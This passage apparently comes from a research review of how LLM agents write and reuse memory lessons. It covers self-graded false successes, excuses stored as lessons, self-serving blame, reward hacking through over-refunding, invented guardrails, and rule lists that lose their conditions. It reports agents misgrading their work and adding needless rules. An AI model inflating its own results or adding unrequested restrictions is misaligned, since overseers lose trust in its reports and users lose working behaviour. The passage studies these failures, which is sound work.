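Their remedy, LUCID, changes a stored success to a failure when there is a visible sign that the query went wrong. There are three such signs:

- The query crashes, times out or returns different results when run twice.
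- It returns nothing although the question calls for an answer.
- It filters on a name or other text value that isn't in the question, and that the agent may have copied from another memory.

None of these checks needs the correct answer or another call to a model. They miss many wrong queries, but 90% of the queries they flag are wrong, which can be enough for the remedy to work. If correcting a false success gains g on average and wrongly downgrading a real one loses h, flagging helps when more than h/(g + h) of the flagged memories are wrong. If g and h are equal, more than half must be wrong.

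Averaged over two orderings of the questions, the agent answered 52.4% correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. LUCID beat self-graded memory by 1.9 percentage points in one ordering (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (2.1 to 5.6). Self-graded memory helped slightly even though 42% of its recorded successes were false, and correcting some of the grades helped more. This is reasonable evidence that the grades affected the agent's behaviour, although it comes from a single benchmark. The researchers could have strengthened it by downgrading the same number of BIRD memories at random. They did this with the factual memory, where it made the grades less accurate.

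The evidence that errors compound over time is weaker. The agent erred on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved memories were false successes, and on 61% when all of them were. Asadolahi and colleagues built this relationship into a model in which false successes cause errors, which become new false successes. The model predicts that 45% of stored successes will be false, close to the actual 42%. A version without this feedback predicts 28%.

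But the lower figure assumes that the agent would err on only 32% of all questions with a clean memory, and it erred on 47.6% without any memory. Clean memories may not account for the whole difference. Similar questions often contain similar traps, so a question that resembles past failures is probably harder whatever the memory contains. The relationship held within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but those levels are broad. The comparison with LUCID is better evidence of harm because the agent answered the same questions with and without the corrected grades.

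### The self-confirmation trap

An agent can grade a run correctly and still store a wrong lesson from it. *Beyond Self-Reflection*, a preprint by Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), uses the term "self-confirmation trap" for a lesson that endorses or excuses a mistake made during the run. In its example, the rules forbid customers from paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries this and the payment is rejected. The agent recognizes the failure but decides that it did things in the wrong order, so it stores advice to reorder the steps and try the forbidden payment method again.

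The definition excludes accurate records of failures. It also excludes mistakes the model introduces when it writes the lesson, so the trap covers only some false lessons.

Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate" between writing something to memory and using it. Zhu and colleagues add such a gate in their method, called EDV for "execute, distill, verify":

1. Two different models each attempt the task twice without seeing each other's work.
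2. A third model compares the four trajectories and proposes lessons, stating when each one applies.
3. The two models that did the task review each lesson separately against the trajectories, the task rules and the feedback from the environment.
4. The program stores a lesson only if both reviewers approve it.

Three people labelled stored lessons from simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, without knowing which method had produced them. They found the trap in 22% of lessons when an agent simply reflected on its own run, 16% with ReasoningBank, 11% with a version of ReasoningBank that compares four runs by one model, and 5% with EDV. The rates would probably be lower across all tasks, because the researchers included only tasks with at least one failed run.

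The gate also rejected some good advice. The published rates imply that, of 100 proposed lessons, 80 would be correct and 20 wrong. The two reviewers together would reject about 14 of the correct lessons and nearly 18 of the wrong ones. This seems a good trade if a wrong lesson does more harm than a correct one does good, which probably varies from task to task.

These reviewers seem to have shared fewer errors than the GPT models that checked Haiku. One rejected 60% of wrong lessons and the other 68%. If their errors were independent, both would approve a wrong lesson 12.8% of the time (0.40 × 0.32), close to the observed 12%. This may be because Zhu and colleagues' reviewers could check the lessons against trajectories and rules, while the GPT models had only their own knowledge of the facts. If so, giving a second judge better evidence may matter more than choosing a stronger model.

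EDV also improved results on τ²-bench, the set of customer-service tasks that includes the retail ones. The agent solved 76.4% of them without memory, 77.7% with simple self-reflection, 79.0% with ReasoningBank and 86.6% with EDV. The gate may not account for all of EDV's advantage, because three different models contributed to its lessons and only one contributed to those of the other methods. The agent also repeated the tasks its lessons came from, although Zhu and colleagues report some transfer to held-out tasks. In selected cases, they removed or corrected a retrieved lesson that contained the trap, and the agent then repeated the mistake less often. This is more direct evidence that the trap affects behaviour.

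### Do agents flatter themselves?

A model can mark its own wrong answers as correct even if it doesn't favor its own work. If it gives a wrong answer because it has learned a false fact, it will probably use the same false fact to grade the answer. The GPT models' errors also suggest this, since they tended to err where Haiku did even though Haiku's answers were not their own. Some inflation may still come from a model's preference for its own work. A study could measure that by showing a model the same answers labelled as its own and as another agent's, and comparing the grades.

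Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, ran a similar test on explanations of failure. In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances but other people's failures on the people themselves. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures that could plausibly be the agent's fault or not. Each model read every account twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and each time had to choose whether the cause was internal or external to the agent.

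Half of the accounts described two agents working together. In 23% to 31% of these, depending on the model, the model blamed something external when it took the agent's role but blamed the agent when it acted as a reviewer. The reverse happened in only 3% to 10%. Because the text was the same both times, the role itself must have affected many of the answers.

In the other half, an agent had worked for a human user, and the models' answers were less self-serving. Most models usually blamed the agent in both roles, and GPT-5.1 did so in 94% of cases. It changed its answer in the self-serving direction in only 5% of cases. An agent that always blames itself could also write false lessons, for example by storing a new rule when the user's instructions had been unclear.

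The researchers deliberately left the true causes of these failures open, so the changes show that the answers were inconsistent but not which answer was wrong. They then tested cases with known causes, where an agent had either lacked the evidence it needed or reasoned badly from sufficient evidence. Three models took both roles on two sets of these tasks. In two of the six combinations of model and task set, fewer than half of the changes between roles were self-serving. The self-serving tendency therefore appears in some models and situations but not all.

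*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people more directly. In a two-player game, 764 people and 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B rated their own responsibility for good and bad outcomes. The agents tended to take more credit than blame, but by a smaller margin than people did. They also used a narrower range of the rating scale, which may partly explain the smaller margin.

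None of these experiments measured lessons stored in memory, but they suggest that the wording of the instruction matters. ReasoningBank has its judge act as an expert evaluating a web agent, which is closer to the reviewer's role. That may reduce excuses that come from playing the agent, but it gives the judge no new facts.

### Lessons that please the scorer

Even an accurate grade can reward the wrong behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent whose accumulated experience leads it to refund customers too readily.

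Suppose customers rate each conversation with a shop's agent, and those who get a refund usually give five stars. The agent stores the ratings correctly and concludes that refunds lead to high ratings. It might then offer a refund to someone who only asked when a parcel would arrive. The lesson is true, so comparing it with the record would reveal no error. But the rating doesn't measure what the refund costs the shop or whether the agent answered the customer's question.

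This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Retrieving the most highly rated conversations would be enough to fill the agent's context with refunds, even if the agent had no desire to please anyone. A signal like LUCID's wouldn't detect the problem, since the refund goes through without an error. Reviewers like those in EDV could detect it if they had the shop's refund policy and the policy ruled out such refunds.

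## Lessons written from chance outcomes

Even a correct grade can mislead an agent about its decision, because good choices sometimes fail and poor ones sometimes succeed by chance. If a tool works 84% of the time, an agent that picks it will still fail in about one run in six. To write a lesson after such a failure, the agent has to explain a result that may be due only to chance, and it may conclude that it should have used a different tool.

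### Outcome bias in people

People make a similar mistake, known as outcome bias, when they judge a decision by its result even though the result doesn't affect how good the decision was. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man with a heart condition whose physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

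Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the difference smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed 692 people only one version each. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count.

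Learning from an outcome is often reasonable. Baron and Hershey give the example of a deck with an unknown number of red cards, where each draw gives some information about the deck. If the deck is known to be ordinary and each card is put back after the draw, drawing teaches nothing. Most of an agent's tools fall between these two cases. The first failure of a new tool is useful evidence, but one more failure of a tool with hundreds of recorded runs adds very little.

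### The two-tool experiment

In October 2026, Nakayashiki tested whether a lesson written from a chance outcome changes an agent's next decision. The study was registered, so the plan and analysis code were fixed and public before the main run. It is a single-author preprint that no outside human reviewer has assessed. Language models did most of the design, analysis and drafting under the author's direction.

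The study uses 256 invented worlds. Each has a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that do the same job at the same cost. A log gives the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Each test then has three steps:

1. The program presents a scripted previous run in which an agent used one of the tools. The experiment assigns the outcome, which is either a success or a temporary error.
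2. A model reads this run and writes a lesson, using the success or failure instruction from ReasoningBank's released code with small changes.
3. A new session of the same model reads the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, then names the tool it would use first in the next run.

The memory item is either the lesson or one of several controls, such as an irrelevant fact about the task. Eleven current models gave 90,084 valid answers. The models named a tool but never ran it, so the study measures the effect of reading one lesson once.

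In a sample world, the task is to export the nightly sales records. The better tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's record to 202 of 241 (83.8%), and it would take 95 failures in a row to bring it below the other tool's. An operator would be right to suspect a fault long before that, but a single temporary error is not enough reason to suspect one.

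The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after a run with the better one.

| Result of the previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failure | 11.6% | 0.4% |

Even without a lesson, news of a failure might make a model switch tools. To allow for this, Nakayashiki subtracts the change in the second column from the change in the first:

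(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is 9.7 to 12.6 points. Within each row, both groups of answers came from models that had read the same log and result, so the lesson gave them no new evidence about the tools. Simply having a lesson in memory wasn't enough to cause the switch. After a failure, models with a lesson written from a success chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time.

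The average harm would be modest. In the sales example, using the worse tool raises the chance of failure from about 16% to 40%, so an extra 11.2 wrong choices per 100 runs that follow a failure would cause fewer than three extra failures.

The lesson also had almost no effect without a recent failure. When models read a failure lesson but learned that the previous run with the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The effect might therefore fade after the next success, although the study didn't follow agents over several runs. The study had no control in which the memory item recorded the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect could come from reading about the same failure twice.

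### Independent failures and possible faults

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points with this statement and 18.1 points without it.

Without the statement, a model could reasonably wonder whether the latest error came from a fault that persisted. The prompt described both tools as operational and the log as stable for months, but neither rules out a new fault. Some of the 18.1 points may therefore be excessive caution and not a clear mistake. In the worlds with the statement, the better tool was the right choice whatever had just happened, so the 4.2 points are a better measure of plain error. The comparison doesn't prove that the statement caused the difference, since the two halves contain different worlds.

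### Differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the four situations in the table. The estimates for Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7 points) and GPT-6 Luna (3.1) were small and didn't pass the stricter of the study's two statistical tests. The other six models showed a clear effect, ranging from 10.5 points in Grok 4.7 to 35.2 in Qwen 3.8 Max, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 27.7. Each model read only its own lessons, so these figures don't show whether a model wrote worse lessons or followed them less carefully.

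After one failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote in its memory that when one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. This is sensible advice where a run allows a second attempt. But the model started the next run with the worse tool, which had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs, compared with 309 for the better one. It cited its earlier advice, although that advice applied only after a failure and nothing had failed yet in the new run.

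Grok 4.7 wrote a worse lesson after a failed software build. It wrote that a tool should not be chosen from long-run averages alone, and called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break". When tools are stable and failures are independent, that rate is the best available guide. The model then chose the worse tool for the next build.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote after one failure that the original choice had been sound and that a tool with an 88% success rate should fail about once in eight runs. It advised staying with that tool. Nakayashiki chose the Qwen and Grok examples by fixed rules from cases where the lesson had changed the answer, and did not count how often lessons took each form.

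One of the controls was a bare order to use the worse tool first on every run. Across all four combinations of tool and outcome, it raised the rate of worse-tool choices by an average of 13.7 percentage points, almost entirely because of four models. Kimi K3 never followed the order in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool in only four. Yet both were clearly affected by their own failure lessons, so testing them only with planted commands would have missed the problem.

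### Over-correction without self-flattery

A lucky success could in principle do as much damage as an unlucky failure. An agent might use the worse tool, succeed by chance, and store a lesson that it had made a good choice. Repeating that choice would lead to more failures.

The experiment found almost no such effect. After a success with the worse tool, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. After a failure with it, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The same subtraction gives:

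(0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 percentage points

The confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest estimate. It chose the worse tool again in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact. The error in this study is therefore over-correction, in which an agent abandons a sound choice because it failed once.

Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain the difference. The failure instruction presupposes that something about the run was at fault and requires "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which encourages a change even if the decision was sound. The scripts also differ in that the agent gives a reason for using the better tool but none for using the worse one.

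The log probably matters too, since the worse tool's record plainly conflicts with a lesson that the tool is a good choice. But advice to try another tool after an error makes no claim about which tool is more reliable, so a model can accept both the log and the advice, and then apply the advice at the wrong time.

The result doesn't show that self-flattering lessons are rare in general, because these models knew the true outcome and had a reliable log to check the lesson against. The agents with self-graded memories often had neither.

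### Two changes to the writing instruction

Nakayashiki tried two ways to reduce the over-correction. One was to add three sentences to the existing instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, not to treat a single outcome as proof that the decision was right or wrong, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. With this addition, the share of choices that went to the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

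The other change uses the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and tells the model to say so if nothing about the task needs to change. The share fell to 3.1%. Because this version changes two things, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the neutral wording and how much from letting the model say that nothing needs to change.

The table gives the share of worse-tool choices after a chance failure for the six models with a clear effect.

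| Model | Original instruction | With the note | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The note clearly helped Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, but not Qwen, Mistral or Kimi. The neutral instruction helped every model except Mistral. In one lesson written with the note, Mistral still advised switching tools immediately after a certain database error, and it followed this advice at the start of the next run. The note may have failed here because the lesson only recommended a response to the error and didn't criticise the original decision.

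A bigger uncertainty is whether these instructions would keep an agent from learning lessons it should learn. Every failure in the study was temporary. If a tool had been permanently broken, the right lesson would have been to stop using it, and a model allowed to change nothing might have missed that. A fair test would mix chance failures with real faults and measure how often the agent draws a lesson from chance and how often it misses a real fault.

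### Instructions that presuppose a fault

A model can also invent a failure when every recorded run was fine. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that improve the software around an agent, including its prompts and the guardrails that block certain actions. Guardrails are parts of the program rather than written lessons, but the model chooses them in a similar way, by reading past runs and deciding what to prevent.

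The models read records of a simple invented board game and could add up to four components to the agent's software. The right choice was to add none. One component was a guardrail against a "special-rule violation", which in this game meant an illegal castling move. The game could not generate such a move, and in the main test every move carried a tag marking it as legal.

The models added the guardrail in 15 of 60 runs when some of the games happened to include repeated moves to the same square, and in none of 60 runs when the games had no notable pattern. One model's explanation was that the repeated moves "likely violate a special-rule". Real board games have rules about repetition and occupied squares, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models took such a rule from their general knowledge.

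They then changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Runs in which the model added the guardrail |
|---|---|
| Repeated square, original instruction | 15 of 60 |
| Other patterns that don't resemble a familiar game rule | 0 of 180 |
| A statement that the tags are authoritative and the rules complete | 0 of 60 |
| An instruction that doesn't presuppose failures | 0 of 60 |

The original instruction referred to "failing games" and told the models to remove the failures. The replacement referred to "logged games" and asked for whatever guardrails the games warranted. This change isolates the effect of wording better than Nakayashiki's neutral instruction does, because the other conditions stayed the same.

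However, the result depends heavily on GLM-5.1, which accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. Two of the five models never added the guardrail. Neutral wording also didn't always prevent the guardrail in a longer version of the experiment, where models could add components over four rounds but never remove them. By the end, 11 of 60 runs had added it, even though the models could see that the agent's score was already perfect. Being able to keep adding components seems to have led some models to find something to fix.

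The unnecessary guardrail never blocked a legal move, so this experiment shows that models can invent a failure, but not that doing so harmed the agent. In Nakayashiki's worlds, the failure was real, but the model imagined a fault in its decision. Both studies suggest that developers should be careful about asking a model what went wrong before they have established that its decision was at fault.

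### When avoiding an option prevents correction

An over-cautious lesson may also outlast an over-confident one, as with Du's hypothetical agent that stops calling a working interface. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) describe the same pattern in people and organisations and call it the hot stove effect. They show that learning by repeating successful actions creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are.

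The bias arises because a learner that avoids options it rates badly will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates, as Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*.

Suppose an agent has a tool that works 70% of the time and tries a new one that works 80% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the agent stores "avoid the new tool" and never uses it again. One agent in five would give up the better tool this way. If the new tool worked only half the time, half of the agents would start with a lucky success and overrate it, but they would keep using it and soon see it fail.

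Nakayashiki's study did not test this. Each model made one choice and no tool ran, so the models had no later evidence to collect or miss. The long logs would also offer some protection, since they keep the better tool's past successes on record even if the agent stops using that tool. An agent that keeps only its written lesson, or has just started using a tool, has no such record.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 text games with hidden rules, provides one observed example. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, an agent using Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its own prompt to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have succeeded. The games are deterministic, so the failure wasn't bad luck. The agent drew too broad a conclusion from an accurate result. But as with a lesson drawn from bad luck,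 following the rule would keep the agent from finding the combination that disproves it.

Li and colleagues argue that keeping the full record of past games avoids this problem, because the agent can recheck the evidence and revise its conclusions. Their results are mixed. With Kimi K3, an agent that reread its full history averaged 48.0, against 40.4 for one that wrote Reflexion-style lessons. With Claude Opus 5, the two were almost equal (48.2 and 48.8). The method that rewrites its own prompt, which produced the bad rule about gems, scored highest with that model, at 51.3. Written lessons can evidently help overall even when some of them block useful experiments. A full record also can't show what would have happened with a combination the agent never tried.

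An agent sometimes has to try an option again to correct a false warning about it. Denrell and March find that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. By that reasoning, deleting lessons after a fixed period, as GitHub's Copilot does after 28 days, could do more than remove outdated facts. The agent may then return to a tool it had wrongly rejected, but it will also return to tools that really are bad.

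Another option is to require more evidence before the agent stores a warning. In one of Du's examples, an agent has to cite three specific failures before it can call an interface unreliable. A tool that works 80% of the time has a 20% chance of failing on the first attempt, but only a 0.8% chance of failing on all of the first three. The agent also has to count successes, because even this tool would accumulate three failures in about 15 runs.

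## Rule lists built over many tasks: merging, rewriting and over-general rules

A single failed run is weak evidence for a warning, so an agent can compare runs from many tasks and write down the general lessons they share. It reads this rule list before starting a new task. Rule lists have produced some large gains. But as a list grows, a model has to merge, reword and shorten the lessons, and studies from 2025 and 2026 found that this process can turn sound experience into bad advice.

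### ExpeL: rules with votes

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an early version, *ExpeL*. The agent first works through a set of training tasks with Reflexion, and the program saves every trajectory. A second model, GPT-4, then writes rules after reading either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, to find what made the difference, or several successes at different tasks, to find what they have in common.

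GPT-4 also reads the current list and can make up to four changes at a time. It can add a rule, edit one, or vote for or against one. A new rule starts with a count of 2. An edit or a vote in favour adds 1, a vote against subtracts 1, and the program deletes a rule when its count reaches 0. The votes offer some protection against misleading runs, since even a successful run can contain poor choices.

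The agent then gets a single attempt at each new task, with the whole rule list and the most similar successful training runs in its context. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, success rose from 28% with plain ReAct to 39% on HotpotQA, and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. Rules alone were more useful than past runs alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%) but less useful on ALFWorld (50% against 55%).

In one variation, GPT-4 also read the reflections that the agent had written between attempts, and HotpotQA success fell to 29%, barely better than ReAct. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained made-up claims that misled GPT-4. If so, the trajectories were a better source of rules than the agent's reflections on them.

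### How a rule loses its conditions

The following example is invented, but it uses ExpeL's procedure on household tasks like the mug game.

1. An agent fails to put a clean mug in the coffee machine because it never washes the mug, then succeeds on its second attempt. GPT-4 compares the two runs and adds the rule "If the task asks for a clean object, wash it in the sink before you put it in place." The count is 2.
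2. GPT-4 reads another pair of runs, in which washing a plate made the difference, and votes for the rule. The count is 3.
3. GPT-4 reads a batch of successes in which the agent washed a cup, a knife and a lettuce. It edits the rule to "Wash objects in the sink before you put them in place." The count is 4.
4. A new task asks the agent to put a mug on a desk. The agent reads the rule, carries the mug to the sink, and runs out of actions.

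Although every run in this example was accurate and every success was real, the rule went wrong in the third step, when GPT-4 dropped the condition "if the task asks for a clean object". All the tasks in that batch happened to be cleaning tasks, so nothing in it contradicted the shorter version.

ExpeL's prompt encourages this kind of edit. It tells the model to rewrite any rule that is "not general enough", and not to mention the trials in the rules because every rule should be "GENERALLY APPLICABLE". It has no matching instruction for a rule that is too general, although the model could narrow one as an improvement. The prompt tells the model to vote against a rule only if it contradicts or duplicates another rule, which doesn't clearly cover a rule that a run has contradicted. The edit also raised the rule's count, so GPT-4 would now have to vote against it four times to remove it. The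 agent reads the whole list before every task, with no retrieval step that might leave out the washing rule when the task is only to move a mug.

A rule's usefulness can also depend on how a benchmark awards points. One of ExpeL's rules for HotpotQA was to "consider the answer might be in the observations already made". Zhao and colleagues think this is why the agent began to end its runs with the most probable answer instead of "Unknown". Guessing makes sense on HotpotQA because a wrong answer scores no lower than a missing one. An agent that answers medical questions should often admit that it doesn't know, but the rule leaves out the condition that makes guessing worthwhile.

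### Dynamic Cheatsheet: rewriting the whole text

ExpeL finishes its list before the test begins. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, instead have the model update its notes after every question:

y(t) = Gen(x(t), M(t))

M(t+1) = Cur(M(t), x(t), y(t))

Here x(t) is the question, M(t) is the current memory text, and y(t) is the answer. Gen answers the question using the memory, and Cur writes the next version of the memory. They can be the same model with different instructions. Cur can change or omit any of the old text, whereas Reflexion's program appends each new reflection to the old ones. Cur doesn't see the correct answers, so it must judge for itself whether a solution is worth keeping. In another version, the program also looks up three similar past questions, and the model revises its notes before it answers.

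The best result came from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99%. With the same instructions but an empty memory, it reached only 19%, so most of the gain came from the notes. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, and it reused this for the rest of the puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't store a general method like this and improved only from 12% to 14%.

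This puzzle suits a written memory unusually well because all the questions have the same form, one program solves them, and simple arithmetic shows whether an answer is right. Results on other tasks were more mixed. Claude's score on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics exam rose from 23% to 50%, but the new instructions alone raised it to 37%. GPT-4o's score on a set of engineering questions fell from 53% to 44% when it used the version without a lookup step.

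Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty method in the notes can spread to similar questions as easily as a good one. They also noticed that the model sometimes wrote a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the content. If the program saves that remark as the new memory, the old lessons are lost.

### From 18,282 tokens to 122

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of this loss. The researchers ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as email and payments. After 60 steps, the memory contained 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved with no memory.

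They call this context collapse. Losing the notes would explain a return to 63.7%, but not the further drop. The remaining 122 tokens may have misled the agent, or the further drop may have been chance, since this is a case study and not an average over many runs.

Their own method, ACE, avoids full rewrites. The memory is a list of short items, each with an identifier and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model role carries out the task, a second draws lessons from the run, and a third writes only the new items. Ordinary code then adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates, so the model never has to copy thousands of tokens correctly to save one lesson.

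In a test of this remedy on AppWorld's easier tasks, ACE's accuracy was 67.3% when the model rewrote the whole text and 76.2% when it added items separately. Saving the lessons as separate items therefore accounted for 8.9 of the 12.5 points that ACE gained over the agent without memory.

Editing lessons separately preserves false ones as well as true ones, and the helpful and harmful counts depend on a model's judgement. On FiNER, where a model labels figures in financial reports, accuracy without memory was 70.7%. When ACE updated its notes during the test, accuracy was 76.7% if ACE could see the correct answers and 67.3% if it couldn't. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that misleading signals can corrupt the memory without reliable feedback.

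### Rewriting lessons from sound experience

The writing may not be the only problem in the FiNER result, because the experience itself may already have been misleading. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tried to isolate the effect of the writing. They used experience that should have been useful, either problems the agent had already solved or problems with correct solutions attached, and varied only how the model turned it into lessons. In one condition, the model summarised everything in a single pass, while in another it received the material in batches and updated its earlier lessons each time.

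The study covers several methods, including ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, and models from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Its tasks include ALFWorld, WebShop, AppWorld and a new set of puzzles called ARC-AGI Stream. Each puzzle gives the model pairs of coloured grids, and the model writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers generated the puzzles from six known types, so they could check whether a lesson mixed up different types.

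Performance often rose at first and then fell as agents drew lessons from more examples. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 mini used Agent Workflow Memory, a 2024 method that turns successful runs into step-by-step procedures. It scored 0.64 with lessons from eight examples but only 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

The most striking result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. It received the correct solutions and wrote lessons from them. When it summarised all 19 together, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round. (The abstract gives 54% as the share GPT-5.4 failed, but according to the results this is roughly the share it still solved.)

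The starting point of 100% is somewhat misleading because the researchers picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved. They also ran a larger test, with ten runs on 33 puzzles.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

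The last column has the same selection problem, so the averages are a fairer measure. One pass barely changed average accuracy, but ten passes lowered it by 20 points, which is good evidence that repeated updating is harmful. Even the result after one pass is disappointing, since the lessons came from correct solutions to the same puzzles.

More capable models had the same problem. In another experiment, a coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its own notes.

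| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues say that all four models fell to or below their level without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own. Comparing the final score with the best score also exaggerates the decline a little, because the best score is partly luck. Still, two of the models ended ten points lower than they scored without memory.

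### Lessons against the original runs

If rewriting loses information, an agent might do better with the original logs of past runs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this by placing those logs directly in the context. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld. ACE had no access to correct answers in this comparison.

| Model | No memory | Logs of past runs | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
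|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |

The logs scored much higher here. The results were closer on AppWorld, where ACE outscored the full set of logs 74% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Suzgun and colleagues had found the reverse on their 2024 mathematics exam, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50% with edited notes and 27% with its full history. The two findings may be compatible, because the histories differed. Claude's consisted of its own unchecked answers, many of them wrong, to questions that had little in common. The ALFWorld logs contained successful runs on similar tasks, which an agent can largely copy. ExpeL's results fit this explanation, since past runs helped more than rules on ALFWorld and rules helped more on HotpotQA.

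Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that keeping every run isn't a permanent solution either, because the logs grow without limit. They recommend keeping the original runs as evidence and letting the agent decide when to summarise. On ARC-AGI Stream, agents with this choice kept mostly original runs and generally did better than agents that had to write lessons at every step.

### Where the errors come from

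To find out which part of an update causes the damage, the same researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could read or change as it processed the puzzles one at a time.

| What the model does at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Reads existing lessons but can only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but can't rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Adds new lessons without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
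| Keeps the original runs and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

They conclude that rewriting is the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Banning changes to old lessons recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the first and last rows. Hiding the old lessons as well recovered another 20. Old lessons therefore seem to distort new ones even when the model can't edit them, much as an old reflection can influence the next one in Reflexion. The model lost the remaining 6.6 points when it first turned a run into a lesson.

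Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three kinds of error that arose although the source experience was sound:

- **Wrong grouping.** When the model had to write lessons from eight new puzzles at every step, it often combined different types of puzzle in one lesson. With more freedom, it eventually kept examples of all six types in its memory.
- **Lost conditions.** On ALFWorld, lessons about one kind of task misled the agent on a similar one. The pair of tasks they use as an example is putting an object somewhere and cleaning it first, so the invented rule about washing has a real counterpart.
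- **Too narrow a fit.** When all the puzzles came from one type, the lessons described the particular puzzles the model had seen. Accuracy stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations.

In one WebShop memory, a stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought the product. Deleting that one procedure raised the success rate, which is more direct evidence of harm than a falling average.

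### Gains that depend on the run and the task order

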